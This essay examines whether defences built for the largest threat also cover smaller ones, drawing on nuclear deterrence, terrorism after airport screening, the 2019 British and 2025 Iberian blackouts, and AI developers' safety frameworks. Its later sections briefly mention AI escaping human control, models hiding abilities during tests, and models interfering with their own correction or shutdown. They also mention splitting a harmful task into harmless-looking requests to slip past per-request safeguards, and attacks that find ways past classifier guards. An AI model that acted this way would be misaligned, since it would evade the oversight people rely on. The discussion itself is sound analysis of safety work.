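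Suppose an aggressor would gain 100 from conquering a country and 20 from seizing one border district, but would lose 1,000 if the defender retaliated with nuclear weapons. If both attacks are sure to succeed unless the defender retaliates, he will give up the conquest if he thinks retaliation is more than about 10 per cent likely, and the district if he thinks it is more than about 2 per cent likely. The smaller attack would therefore be easier to deter if retaliation were equally likely in both cases. But a defender who expects nuclear strikes in return has far less reason to retaliate over a district than over the whole country. If the aggressor puts the probability at 50 per cent for the country and 1 per cent for the district, his expected losses are 500 and 10, so he gives up the conquest but still seizes the district.

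American planners faced this problem under massive retaliation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Do We Need Unlimited Forces for Limited War?* (1959) argued in response that the forces built for a general war were also the best deterrent to limited ones. It used "general war" to mean a war in which the United States and a major opponent attack each other's forces, people and economies. In a limited war, the full strength of the major powers does not come under direct attack.

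The argument was that the United States had to rely on its forces for general war to deal with local wars, because it had no practical alternative. An enemy would start a local war only where it had more force locally. Matching that force everywhere would take several times as many troops as the enemy had, because the Soviet bloc could move its troops from one border to another. Sending troops after the fighting began would be too slow if the enemy used nuclear weapons on the ports and airfields.

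In the article's account, those forces would begin with *counterforce*, which means destroying the enemy's bombers and missiles, rather than with bombing cities. If the Soviet Union attacked an American ally, the United States could strike the Soviet long-range forces first and then the troops invading the ally. Soviet leaders would therefore risk losing their ability to attack America for the sake of a local gain.

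The article conceded that the threat to bomb cities might deter a surprise attack on the United States but did nothing to deter aggression anywhere else, including against NATO, because the enemy knew that the United States would bomb cities only as a last resort. Although it defended the coverage argument, the article also expected limited wars in places that mattered too little to justify using the general-war forces, and it recommended modest separate forces for these.

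The article also had weak historical evidence. It credited counterforce with deterring aggression in Europe and other vital areas for the previous ten years, but the Korean War began during that time, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. The article itself named Korea as a place where the enemy had not expected America to intervene, so deterrence evidently depended on more than having the weapons.

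Counterforce also required the United States to be able to destroy Soviet long-range forces before they could be used. The article warned that those forces were improving and that an enemy who felt safer would become more adventurous. Once both sides can strike back after being hit, the threat is much weaker. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, calls a deliberate nuclear strike on such an opponent tantamount to suicide, and expects no state to launch one unless its existence is at stake.

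### The stability-instability paradox

Some strategists thought that nuclear weapons would make small wars more common. The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart suggested in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb would make limited war more likely to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely. Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) traces the idea through later literature. The political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that the Soviets probably felt free to attempt minor ventures despite some chance of retaliation. Robert Jervis generalized the idea in 1984, writing that the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence. Scholars call this the *stability-instability paradox*.

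Writers on the paradox usually credit a 1965 essay by Snyder. Krepon reread it and found that Snyder had presented the idea as one that others often put forward, and had added, "but one could argue precisely the opposite".

The opposite argument is that fear of nuclear war may deter small wars too, because nobody can be sure a small war won't grow into a nuclear one by accident. According to *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021), Jervis himself ended up close to this view, because a challenger could not be certain that the situation would stay under control.

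Schram's model shows that the risk of accidents can work in either direction. One state, the challenger, decides whether to start a conventional war, and the other, the defender, decides whether to fight back. Let w be the defender's chance of winning a war that stays conventional. At any moment, the war may turn nuclear by accident, at a rate n, or end conventionally, at a rate a/(w(1 − w)), where a is a constant. The second rate is lowest when the sides are evenly matched, so even wars last longest. The chance that the war turns nuclear is

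n / (n + a/(w(1 − w))).

For example, if n is 0.01 a month and a is 0.05, a war between equals (w = 0.5) lasts nearly five months on average and has a 4.8 per cent chance of turning nuclear. If w is 0.9, the war lasts less than two months on average and the chance falls to 1.8 per cent.

This danger makes war worse for both sides. A challenger who fears it may decide not to make a challenge, which lets the defender manage with fewer troops. But the defender fears it too and may prefer to give way, in which case he needs more troops to make fighting worthwhile. Nuclear weapons can therefore increase the conventional forces that a state needs for deterrence. Schram thinks this helps to explain why the Eisenhower administration struggled to replace those forces with nuclear weapons. Only the defender can arm in his model, and he notes that some results might not hold if the challenger could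 arm too.

### Tests of the paradox

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested the stability-instability paradox by comparing pairs of states. He found that war was far less likely when both states had nuclear weapons, but that these pairs took more risks in less intense disputes. When only one state had them, both war and lesser disputes were more likely.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2013) reran his analysis with his own data and code. They reported that a computational error had led him to overestimate the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons by a factor of several million. According to their paper, he had estimated that war was 2.7 million times less likely between two nuclear states.

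States that expect to fight each other may be more likely to build nuclear weapons, so a nuclear pair may clash often because of an old quarrel. Bell and Miller therefore accounted for how much each pair had fought before both states had the weapons. With that adjustment, nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars, and not significantly more or less likely to clash at low levels. If only one state had nuclear weapons, low-level conflict was more common but war was not. Bell and Miller attribute this to newly nuclear states widening their interests and getting into disputes with countries they have not fought before.

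Bailo and Goldsmith thought both studies compared nuclear rivals with the wrong countries. Their own data cover 167 countries from 1954 to 2010 and give each pair of countries a yearly score that rises with hostility and deaths.

| States in the pair with nuclear weapons | Number of pairs | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 44 | 0.25 |
| One | 1,627 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 13,813 | 0.01 |

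Most pairs of countries without nuclear weapons have no reason to fight, which weakens the support the averages seem to give the paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith give the example of Botswana and Costa Rica, which count as much in such a comparison as India and Pakistan. The nuclear pairs also vary widely. India and Pakistan averaged 3.54, while 25 of the 44 pairs, including Britain and France, had no conflict.

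What a researcher would like to know is how much India and Pakistan would have fought without nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith estimated this with a method called *synthetic control*:

1. Find pairs of states that fought about as much as India and Pakistan before 1990, when that pair became nuclear, and leave out any pair in which both states had nuclear weapons.
2. Combine these pairs, giving some more weight than others, so that the mixture matches the record of India and Pakistan before 1990 as closely as possible.
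3. Compare what happened in the mixture after 1990 with what happened between India and Pakistan.

India and Pakistan fought more than the mixture, as the paradox predicts. China and India, a nuclear pair from 1988, did not. Neither did North Korea and the United States, which the researchers counted as a nuclear pair from 2006, but they were cautious about North Korea because they had only a few years of data.

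Bailo and Goldsmith drew on a model by the political scientist Robert Powell. They expected more fighting where the weaker state cares more about the dispute, as Pakistan does about Kashmir, and less where neither side cares very much, as with the border between China and India. Both cases fitted the prediction. North Korea did not, even though it is much weaker than the United States and its government's survival is at stake.

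The Kargil War fits this pattern best, but it is hard to interpret. India and Pakistan fought it in Kashmir in 1999, a year after their nuclear tests, and more than 1,000 people were killed. India did not send its troops across the line that divides the region. One specialist attributes this restraint mainly to concern for world opinion and another to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the available evidence can settle the question.

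The paradox is also hard to apply because it has no clear limit on what counts as low-level conflict. *Ignore the Paradox*, published by E-International Relations, describes how commentators used the paradox to support opposite predictions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Andrew Kydd argued that it left Russia free to invade but also left the West free to send weapons, as long as NATO did not fight Russia directly. Emma Ashford and Joshua Shifrinson used it to warn of a wider conventional war. Without a clear limit, the theory cannot be used to tell whether an invasion, arms shipments or a wider conventional war would be small enough to escape the nuclear threat.

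Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, suggest that earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked *indirect conflict*, in which states fight without sending their own armies into battle against each other. When Atwell and Logan added a measure of it, they found that two nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent* gives proxy wars, covert action and cyber operations as examples.

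This looks like switching. Counting only direct clashes would miss it, just as counting only break-ins at the vault would miss the bank's van robberies. But states that are deep rivals may be more likely both to build nuclear weapons and to arm each other's enemies, so the result alone does not prove that the weapons caused the indirect conflict.

The evidence that nuclear weapons make small conflicts more common is suggestive at best. Even without such an effect, the coverage argument holds only if nuclear weapons keep small conflicts within an acceptable limit, and Bell and Miller found no significant reduction in them. Their result counts against the paradox, but it also gives planners no reason to think that deterring nuclear war limits smaller conflicts. The strongest evidence for the coverage argument is the relative calm between China and India, which is a single case.

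### Metal detectors at airports

Terrorism offers better data on switching, because attacks are more frequent than wars and some defences began on a known date. The United States made physical screening of all airline passengers compulsory on 5 January 1973. Koerner's *The Year of the Skyjacker* reports that hijackers had by then seized at least 130 American commercial flights in five years. Evans's *Aircraft Hijacking* counts 277 hijacked aircraft, American and foreign, from 1969 to 1972. In the first eight months of 1973, hijackers took nine foreign aircraft and no American ones.

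Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked what had happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988 and examined six policies. Their method predicts the number of attacks of each kind from earlier numbers of every kind, then checks whether a policy shifted the level. A simplified version with only hijackings (H) and kidnappings (K) has this equation for hijackings in quarter t:

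Hₜ = a + bHₜ₋₁ + cKₜ₋₁ + dMₜ

M is 0 before the metal detectors and 1 afterwards, so d is the model's estimate of their immediate effect on hijackings. A second equation does the same for kidnappings. If d is negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings, the figures are consistent with attackers switching from hijacking to kidnapping.

Enders and Sandler found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other hostage-takings rose. The hostage-takings included kidnappings and *barricade missions*, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Governments then fortified their embassies. In the long run, this reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations, perhaps because a stronger building does not protect a diplomat on the way to work.

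However, some kinds of attack rose and fell together. Metal detectors were installed to prevent hijackings, but they also reduced incidents involving diplomats.

*Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article from the University of Alabama, where Enders later worked, describes the switch from hijackings to other complex operations as one for one. Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley (2006) found a similar pattern when they combined five studies of airport security, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates ways of preventing crime. On average, tighter security was associated with 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more incidents of other kinds per unit of time. The reviewers found no significant effect when they combined the two.

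Four of those five studies used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988, so the five are not independent tests. A statistically insignificant change in the total also doesn't prove that the number of attacks stayed the same. Still, the result shows that an evaluation's conclusion depends heavily on which attacks it counts. CrimeSolutions accurately rates airport security as "Promising" because it reduces hijackings, but a government that read only the rating would not learn about the other attacks.

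### How complete the switch was

One reason to doubt that every prevented hijacking turned into another attack is that many hijackers had aims that no other attack would serve. A man who wanted to get to Cuba, for example, had nothing to gain by kidnapping a diplomat. START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, a summary of research at a University of Maryland centre, draws on 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003. It reports that fewer hijackers tried to divert aircraft to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime.

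The same research found that a cluster of successful hijackings led to more attempts. Preventing one hijacking may therefore prevent several imitations, which would lower the total number of attacks unless the attackers' new methods are imitated in the same way.

Metal detectors may also have caused less of the fall in hijackings, and less of the switch to other attacks, than the simple comparison suggests. Landes, an economist who studied American hijackings from 1961 to 1976, pointed to the growing risk of arrest. The share of hijackers caught within a year rose from 15 per cent in 1968 to 60 per cent in 1972, before the screening of all passengers began, and to 100 per cent from 1973 to 1976. Prison sentences were changing too. Arrests can reduce hijackings without causing a switch to other attacks, because hijackers in prison cannot turn to kidnapping instead.

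The rise in other attacks may also have had causes unrelated to airport security. In *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism*, a study of the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Clauset, Heger and colleagues (2010) argue that competition between armed groups, public opinion and political events can influence whether groups turn to terrorism. If such factors changed in the early 1970s, a model that accounts only for past attacks and government policies might attribute their effects to the metal detectors.

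These objections make complete switching doubtful, but a good deal of switching may still have taken place. The evidence for some switching is fairly strong, because one kind of attack fell as others rose, and similar changes followed the fortification of embassies. Theory also predicts it. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) state in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* that if one kind of attack becomes harder or riskier, rational terrorists use others more.

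Even complete switching would not make the metal detectors useless. In the bank model, the gang switched completely and the loss per attempt still fell from 50 to 8. Counts of attacks don't show whether the harm from terrorism also fell. It could have risen, since an assassination kills by definition while a hijacking may end with everyone unhurt. It could also have fallen, since the worst hijackings are far deadlier than a kidnapping. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) note in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* that the four hijackings of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. That equals the deaths from all transnational terrorist attacks from 1988 to 2000.

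After reviewing the research since 2001, Gaibulloev and Sandler conclude that many counterterrorism policies have done unintended harm, partly by moving attacks elsewhere. For example, stronger defences in the United States and other rich countries after 2001 may have sent attackers to countries with weaker ones. A government that counts only attacks at home can therefore mistake a transfer of harm for a reduction. Gaibulloev and Sandler think governments rely too much on defences that deflect attacks and too little on action against the groups themselves. Weakening a group limits what it can do by any method and in any country, but they warn that such action can also provoke a backlash.

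## Small threats that coincide or add up

Even a defence that leaves attackers nothing to switch to can fail when threats combine, so premise 3 has to be tested separately. Several threats may occur at once, like fires on the same night. One may set off the next, as when a burning house sets fire to the one next door. Or their harm may add up even though no single event is large enough to prompt a response, as when ten factories each discharge less than their permits allow but together poison a river.

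### A reserve for one loss at a time

Supply on an electricity grid has to match demand from second to second. The current in Britain alternates about 50 times a second (50 hertz), and this frequency falls when a power station fails and leaves a shortfall. Grid operators therefore pay batteries and power stations to stand ready with extra power. They hold enough of this *reserve* to replace the largest single source that might fail, which should also be enough to replace any smaller one.

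Let R be the reserve and x₁, …, xₙ the power lost in n failures. The reserve covers each failure singly if R is at least as large as the largest x. It covers them all at once only if

x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ R.

After one failure has used x₁ of the reserve, only R − x₁ is left until the operator can bring in more.

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line north of London. ESO, the company that balanced Britain's electricity supply and demand, was holding reserve for a loss of 1,000 megawatts (MW). The largest single loss it could have suffered at that moment was 969 MW, from a group of generators near Saltend, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). The line was working again within 20 seconds, but by then several generators had cut out. The figures below come from ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

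| Time after the strike | What stopped | Loss (MW) | Total so far (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Small local generators, because of the electrical disturbance | 150 | 150 |
| Under 1 second | Most of the Hornsea wind farm | 737 | 887 |
| About 1 second | Steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station | 244 | 1,131 |
| About 1 second | More small generators, because the frequency was falling fast | 350 | 1,481 |
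| About 1 minute | First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 | 1,691 |
| About 1½ minutes | Second gas turbine at Little Barford | 187 | 1,878 |

Hornsea and the steam turbine together lost 981 MW, just within the reserve. The small generators pushed the total above it, though each was far smaller than the loss the reserve was meant to cover. Even so, the reserve stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz. Then the first gas turbine failed, removing another 210 MW. At any other time the reserve could have covered that loss more than four times over, but all of it was already in use.

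When the frequency reached 48.8 hertz, automatic equipment began cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid. ESO reported that this cut demand by 931 MW and left 1.1 million customers without power. Ofgem put the figures at 892 MW and 1.15 million. It also counted at least 1,990 MW of lost generation by then, partly because it included about 200 MW that seems to have dropped out when the frequency reached 49 hertz. Everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

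Planning for one loss at a time is reasonable if failures are independent and rare. Two power stations that each fail at random once a year will fail within a minute of each other about once in 260,000 years. But a grid with 250 stations, roughly the number of units available to ESO that day, has more than 31,000 pairs, and some pair would fail within a minute of each other about every eight years. Most such pairs would be small enough for the reserve to replace both stations.

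But the failures of 9 August were not independent. The lightning disturbed the voltage at Hornsea, where the controls reacted wrongly and shut down the turbines. At Little Barford, three sensors gave different readings of the steam turbine's speed, and Ofgem thought the lightning had probably caused that too. ESO called the double failure extremely rare. Multiplying the probabilities of the two failures would have made it seem far rarer than it was.

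Holding more reserve would be expensive. According to Ofgem, frequency response and reserve cost £132 million in 2018/19. If doubling them doubled the cost, ten years of the extra reserve would cost £1.32 billion, or about £1,200 for each customer who lost power that afternoon. ESO said that nothing similar had happened for over a decade, so the country may reasonably prefer an occasional short power cut. But people can sensibly decide to accept this gap in protection only if they know that the reserve covers one large loss and not several.

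### When one loss causes another

Many small generators switch themselves off if the frequency falls too fast, because a rapid fall can mean that they have lost their connection to the main grid. The 350 MW in the table was lost this way, after the first losses made the frequency fall.

Suppose every megawatt lost makes another r megawatts drop out. A first loss of x then grows to

x(1 + r + r² + …) = x/(1 − r), if r is less than 1.

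With r = 0.5, an initial loss of 600 MW grows to 1,200 MW. A reserve of 1,000 MW could have replaced the initial loss, but it can't replace the total. If r is 1 or more, no reserve is large enough, because the loss grows until nothing is left to fail.

Ofgem found that ESO's reserve might not have covered even the largest single loss, which ESO had used to size it, because small generators would have disconnected too. If a fault had hit both circuits of the power line serving the generators near Saltend, the grid would have lost their 969 MW and then the output of small generators, for a total of at least 1,600 MW. ESO knew about this danger, but its policy was to hold reserve for some of the extra losses only when something such as bad weather raised the risk, or when it thought the reserve was worth the expense.

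Preventing the losses from happening together can work better than holding more reserve. If the small generators had stayed on, the loss in the first second would have been 981 MW. The industry was already changing the generators' settings in 2019, but had not finished.

Twenty-nine trains also shut down automatically when the grid frequency fell below 49 hertz, and 22 of them needed a technician to restart them. The frequency was back to normal within five minutes, yet the railways cancelled 371 services and cut short another 220.

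### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their whole electricity supply. The original problem was voltage, not frequency. Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Bialek (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Iberian blackout* that producing reactive power raises voltage and absorbing it lowers voltage. Power lines tend to produce reactive power when they carry little current and absorb it when they carry a lot.

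The blackout developed in these steps:

1. At 12:03, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's report, traces the swings to a solar plant producing about 250 MW. Another swing, of a kind common on the European grid, followed at 12:19.
2. The operator reconnected power lines and reduced exports. This stopped the swings, but the lines now carried less current, so the voltage rose.
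3. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation.
4. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output. Each plant that switched off therefore stopped absorbing it, which raised the voltage for the others. Nineteen seconds after the first loss, 727 MW went near Badajoz, and within another two seconds 928 MW went in several provinces.
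5. The frequency then fell, and automatic equipment cut off customers, as it had in Britain. Spain and Portugal lost their connections to France and the whole system collapsed, less than 90 seconds after the voltage began its rapid rise.

A reserve for lost generation would almost certainly not have prevented this, because reserve replaces missing power but does not in itself absorb reactive power. The voltage would have kept rising, and more plants would have switched off. Spain had a reserve that EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, judged sufficient for a loss of 2,000 MW, the output of two nuclear reactors. The first loss was less than a fifth of that, and the three groups of losses in the list total 2,010 MW.

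The official simulations support this. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the investigators found that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the chain of failures. More *inertia*, the spinning mass that slows a fall in frequency, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe's.

A conventional power station in the south might have helped control the voltage, because such stations can adjust how much reactive power they absorb. The operator ordered one to start, but it needed an hour and a half (Government of Spain, 2025). Shunt reactors, which also absorb reactive power, were more readily available, but the operator had disconnected some when the voltage was low during the earlier swings, and staff had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according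 to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

Cutting off customers, which saved the British grid, seems to have made matters worse in Spain. With fewer customers to supply, the lines carried even less current, and Bialek explains that the voltage rose further. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reports that the Spanish government's committee also thought this might have happened. The equipment worked as intended, but its designers had built it to handle a shortage of power.

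Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) attributes the blackout to a series of circumstances far beyond what any grid has to withstand under the *N-1 criterion*, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one component. This is partly fair, since the swings, the weak voltage control and the badly set protective equipment had separate causes. But earlier disconnections caused many of the later ones. If the loss of one transformer can bring down everything else, the grid no longer meets the criterion, however many components have failed by the end.

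Red Eléctrica is not a neutral judge either. It says that power stations failed to control the voltage as the rules required, but the Government of Spain left open whether the stations had failed, Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few of them, or both. According to Bialek, Spain's competition authority began investigating Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026. Red Eléctrica has also begun to let renewable plants control voltage, which should weaken the link in step 4.

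### Losses too small to notice

A grid's reserve responds to sudden events, but some harm adds up without one. Suppose a company suffers a hundred losses of 1 million every year, for a total of 100 million. A single loss of 50 million with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 costs an average of 0.5 million a year, so the small losses cost 200 times as much. If the company investigates only large losses, like the bank that inspects only large transfers, it may never look into the small ones. People can also divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, so a safeguard that judges each request separately may let all of them through.

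Planners who concentrate on the largest threat can rightly reply that an average understates a catastrophe from which nobody can recover. Suppose the company earns 100 million a year before these losses and has savings of 40 million. It can pay for the small losses indefinitely, but a loss of 50 million would bankrupt it. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Bankruptcy would also cost the company all its later business, which the figure of 0.5 million leaves out. Similarly, counting only the people killed in a human extinction leaves out everyone who would have lived afterwards.

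This is a reason to spend more on preventing the catastrophe than its average cost suggests, but doing so may not stop the small losses. Those can also turn a survivable large loss into a catastrophe. If the company had savings of 60 million, it would survive the loss of 50 million. But if its small losses were 105 million a year instead of 100 million, its savings would shrink by 5 million annually. After three years it would have 45 million left, and the same large loss would bankrupt it.

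### Decisive and accumulative risk from AI

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument about artificial intelligence in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). An existential risk is a danger of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Most discussion of such risks from AI concerns what she calls *decisive* risk, in which a sudden, overwhelming event causes the catastrophe. The usual example is a machine that is far more intelligent than people and escapes their control.

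In an *accumulative* risk, AI causes many lesser harms that interact and weaken society over time. Eventually, society collapses after a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms can worsen one another. For example, people who no longer believe official announcements will probably cope less well with a cyberattack on their power supply.

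Kasirzadeh thinks this view can reconcile researchers who worry about AI's present harms with those who worry about extinction, because those harms may help lead to extinction. If she is right, a defence against decisive risk leaves a large gap. A reliable way to shut down a rogue superintelligence would do little about thousands of ordinary systems that work as their owners intend and slowly damage politics or the economy.

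One objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that societies repair themselves. Suppose a society can survive any shock of size 100 or less, AI harms lower that limit by 8 a year, and repairs restore 5. After 20 years the limit is 40, and a shock of 50 is fatal. If repairs restore 8 a year, the limit stays at 100. History gives the objection some support, since the world recovered from the two world wars, influenza pandemic and depression that occurred between 1914 and 1945. The argument is more convincing where the harms damage the means of repair, such as a free press that exposes problems and governments that people trust to fix them.

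Another objection is that a society can be weakened without being permanently destroyed. Evidence that AI spreads false information or disrupts employment is not evidence that these harms would lead to collapse, and Kasirzadeh supports that step with a scenario, not an estimate of its probability. The decisive view also relies heavily on scenarios, so the lack of an estimate is no reason to prefer it. But premise 3 can fail even if society does not collapse. If the combined harm exceeds what society is willing to accept, a defence that keeps each harm within that limit has not covered them together.

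Planners can't prepare only for the largest shock, because earlier harms can reduce the size of shock that would be fatal. In the example above, a defence that stopped only shocks larger than 100 would be enough at the start, but 20 years later it would also have to stop every shock between 40 and 100. This holds even if a critic counts only the final shock as the real threat and treats the earlier harms as *risk factors*, Toby Ord's term in *The Precipice* (2020) for conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely.

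## How AI developers rely on the largest threat

The companies that build the most capable AI models also prepare mainly for large shocks. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published *safety frameworks*, which describe the dangers each company tests its models for and how it will respond if it finds them. The frameworks usually cover help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

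OpenAI and Anthropic do not claim that guarding against the largest threats covers everything else. OpenAI notes in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its other safeguards address many less severe harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves other concerns to the company's rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. Developers do use this reasoning in narrower ways. They test for the worst threat in a group and apply the result to the rest, they plan security around the strongest thieves they hope to stop, and they attack their own models to learn what weaker attackers could do.

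### Choosing threats by severity

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions:

- *Plausible:* OpenAI can trace a path from the AI model to the harm.
- *Measurable:* OpenAI can test models for the ability that would make the harm possible.
- *Severe:* the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *New:* nobody could do the same thing at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
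- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could repair it.

Three dangers met these conditions in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The conditions rank threats by harm and novelty, not by how hard they are to defend against. The last one excludes most of the slow, accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh describes. The second can exclude a danger because nobody knows how to test for it, which has no bearing on how hard it is to stop. OpenAI does keep a second list of dangers that need more research, such as models that hide their abilities during tests.

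Developers disagree about what belongs on the list. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and left it to other policies, and Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety experts were divided over the revision. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that might interfere with people's ability to correct them or shut them down.

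*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve companies monitor only two to four kinds of risk, and most do not explain why they left out the others. Cohere does explain, rejecting several risks because it considers the research on them immature. No company scored above 10 per cent for commitments to look for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet, and nine scored zero. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a team effort to do this.

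These scores measure published promises, not what the companies do, and they apply to a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. But the frameworks give outsiders little reason to believe premise 1, that the chosen threats are the largest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more open about this. Its argument that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe consists of numbered claims, and one of them is that the company's analysis of threats is sufficient. (A *misaligned* model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.)

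Companies and lawmakers also disagree about how much harm counts as severe. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the company's approach to legal requirements, including SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code does not use a death toll as a threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that the code names four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

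| Source of the threshold | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| OpenAI, for legal requirements | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in one incident |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
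| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems, with no figures |

An attack that killed 500 people would exceed the first three thresholds but not OpenAI's own. Anthropic addresses the legal definition in a separate document, so its policy and its legal duties cover different sets of threats.

The $1 billion figure in SB 53 also applies only to damage from "one incident". Ten thousand frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion in total, but no single fraud would come near the figure. Meta is an exception because, according to Stelling and colleagues, it counts widespread economic damage from fraud and scams among the catastrophes it must prevent.

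### Safeguards for one subject and for many

Some safeguards against a severe threat also stop lesser ones, but others do not. OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. The table shows the safeguards OpenAI lists for a model that reaches High.

| Danger | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, before release | Not listed |
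| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes, for large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI also plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches the High level for any danger and can carry out a long attack without human direction.

Security controls appear in every row because a thief who has a copy of the model can remove its other safeguards. Limits on who may use a model and monitoring of its use are also fairly general. Chin separates measures that suit a broad feature of a risk from measures that interrupt one particular path to harm. If the feature is intent to harm, for example, a developer can check who its customers are and look for malicious use, which hinders fraudsters as well as weapon makers. This does little about accidents, for which Chin lists other measures, such as investigating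 the causes of failures.

Other safeguards cover only one subject. For example, Anthropic screens conversations with *classifier guards*, programs that look for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Like the language-model safeguards discussed earlier, these guards may miss harmful requests on other subjects. A larger threat can need wider protection even within the subject of weapons. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as before and applies them to more kinds of use.

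Anthropic has tried to make its own tests of these guards at least as good as outside attacks on them. It used to depend heavily on a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders to find ways past the guards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an automated attacker whose findings matched or exceeded those of all the outsiders together. This is useful, but it doesn't mean the automated attacker finds everything the outsiders find. For example, it could find 90 ways past a guard and still miss 20 of the 60 that the outsiders find.

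OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but it prioritizes tests for biological ones because they could do more harm, and it uses the results as indicators for both. These tests could miss a model that can help only with chemical weapons. Suppose helping someone make a certain biological weapon takes an ability of 7 and helping with a certain chemical weapon takes 4. A model with an ability of 5 would look safe on the biological test, though it could already help with the chemical weapon.

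The numbers are made up, and the biological task might turn out to be the easier one. But the example shows that the coverage argument can be reversed in tests of ability. A defence that withstands a stronger attack also withstands a weaker one of the same kind, but a model that fails a harder task may well succeed at an easier one. A developer who wants one test to stand for several therefore has to choose the task a model would master first, which may not be the most harmful one.

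### Security levels for model weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects against every misuse that requires a stolen copy.

In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for weights, each matched to a category of attacker.

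| Level | Strongest attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading hacking organisations, such as those of capable states |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable of these organisations |

The coverage argument works here only if the largest threat can try everything the smaller ones can. A state agency can try anything a criminal gang can, so the argument holds for outsiders who want to steal the same model weights.

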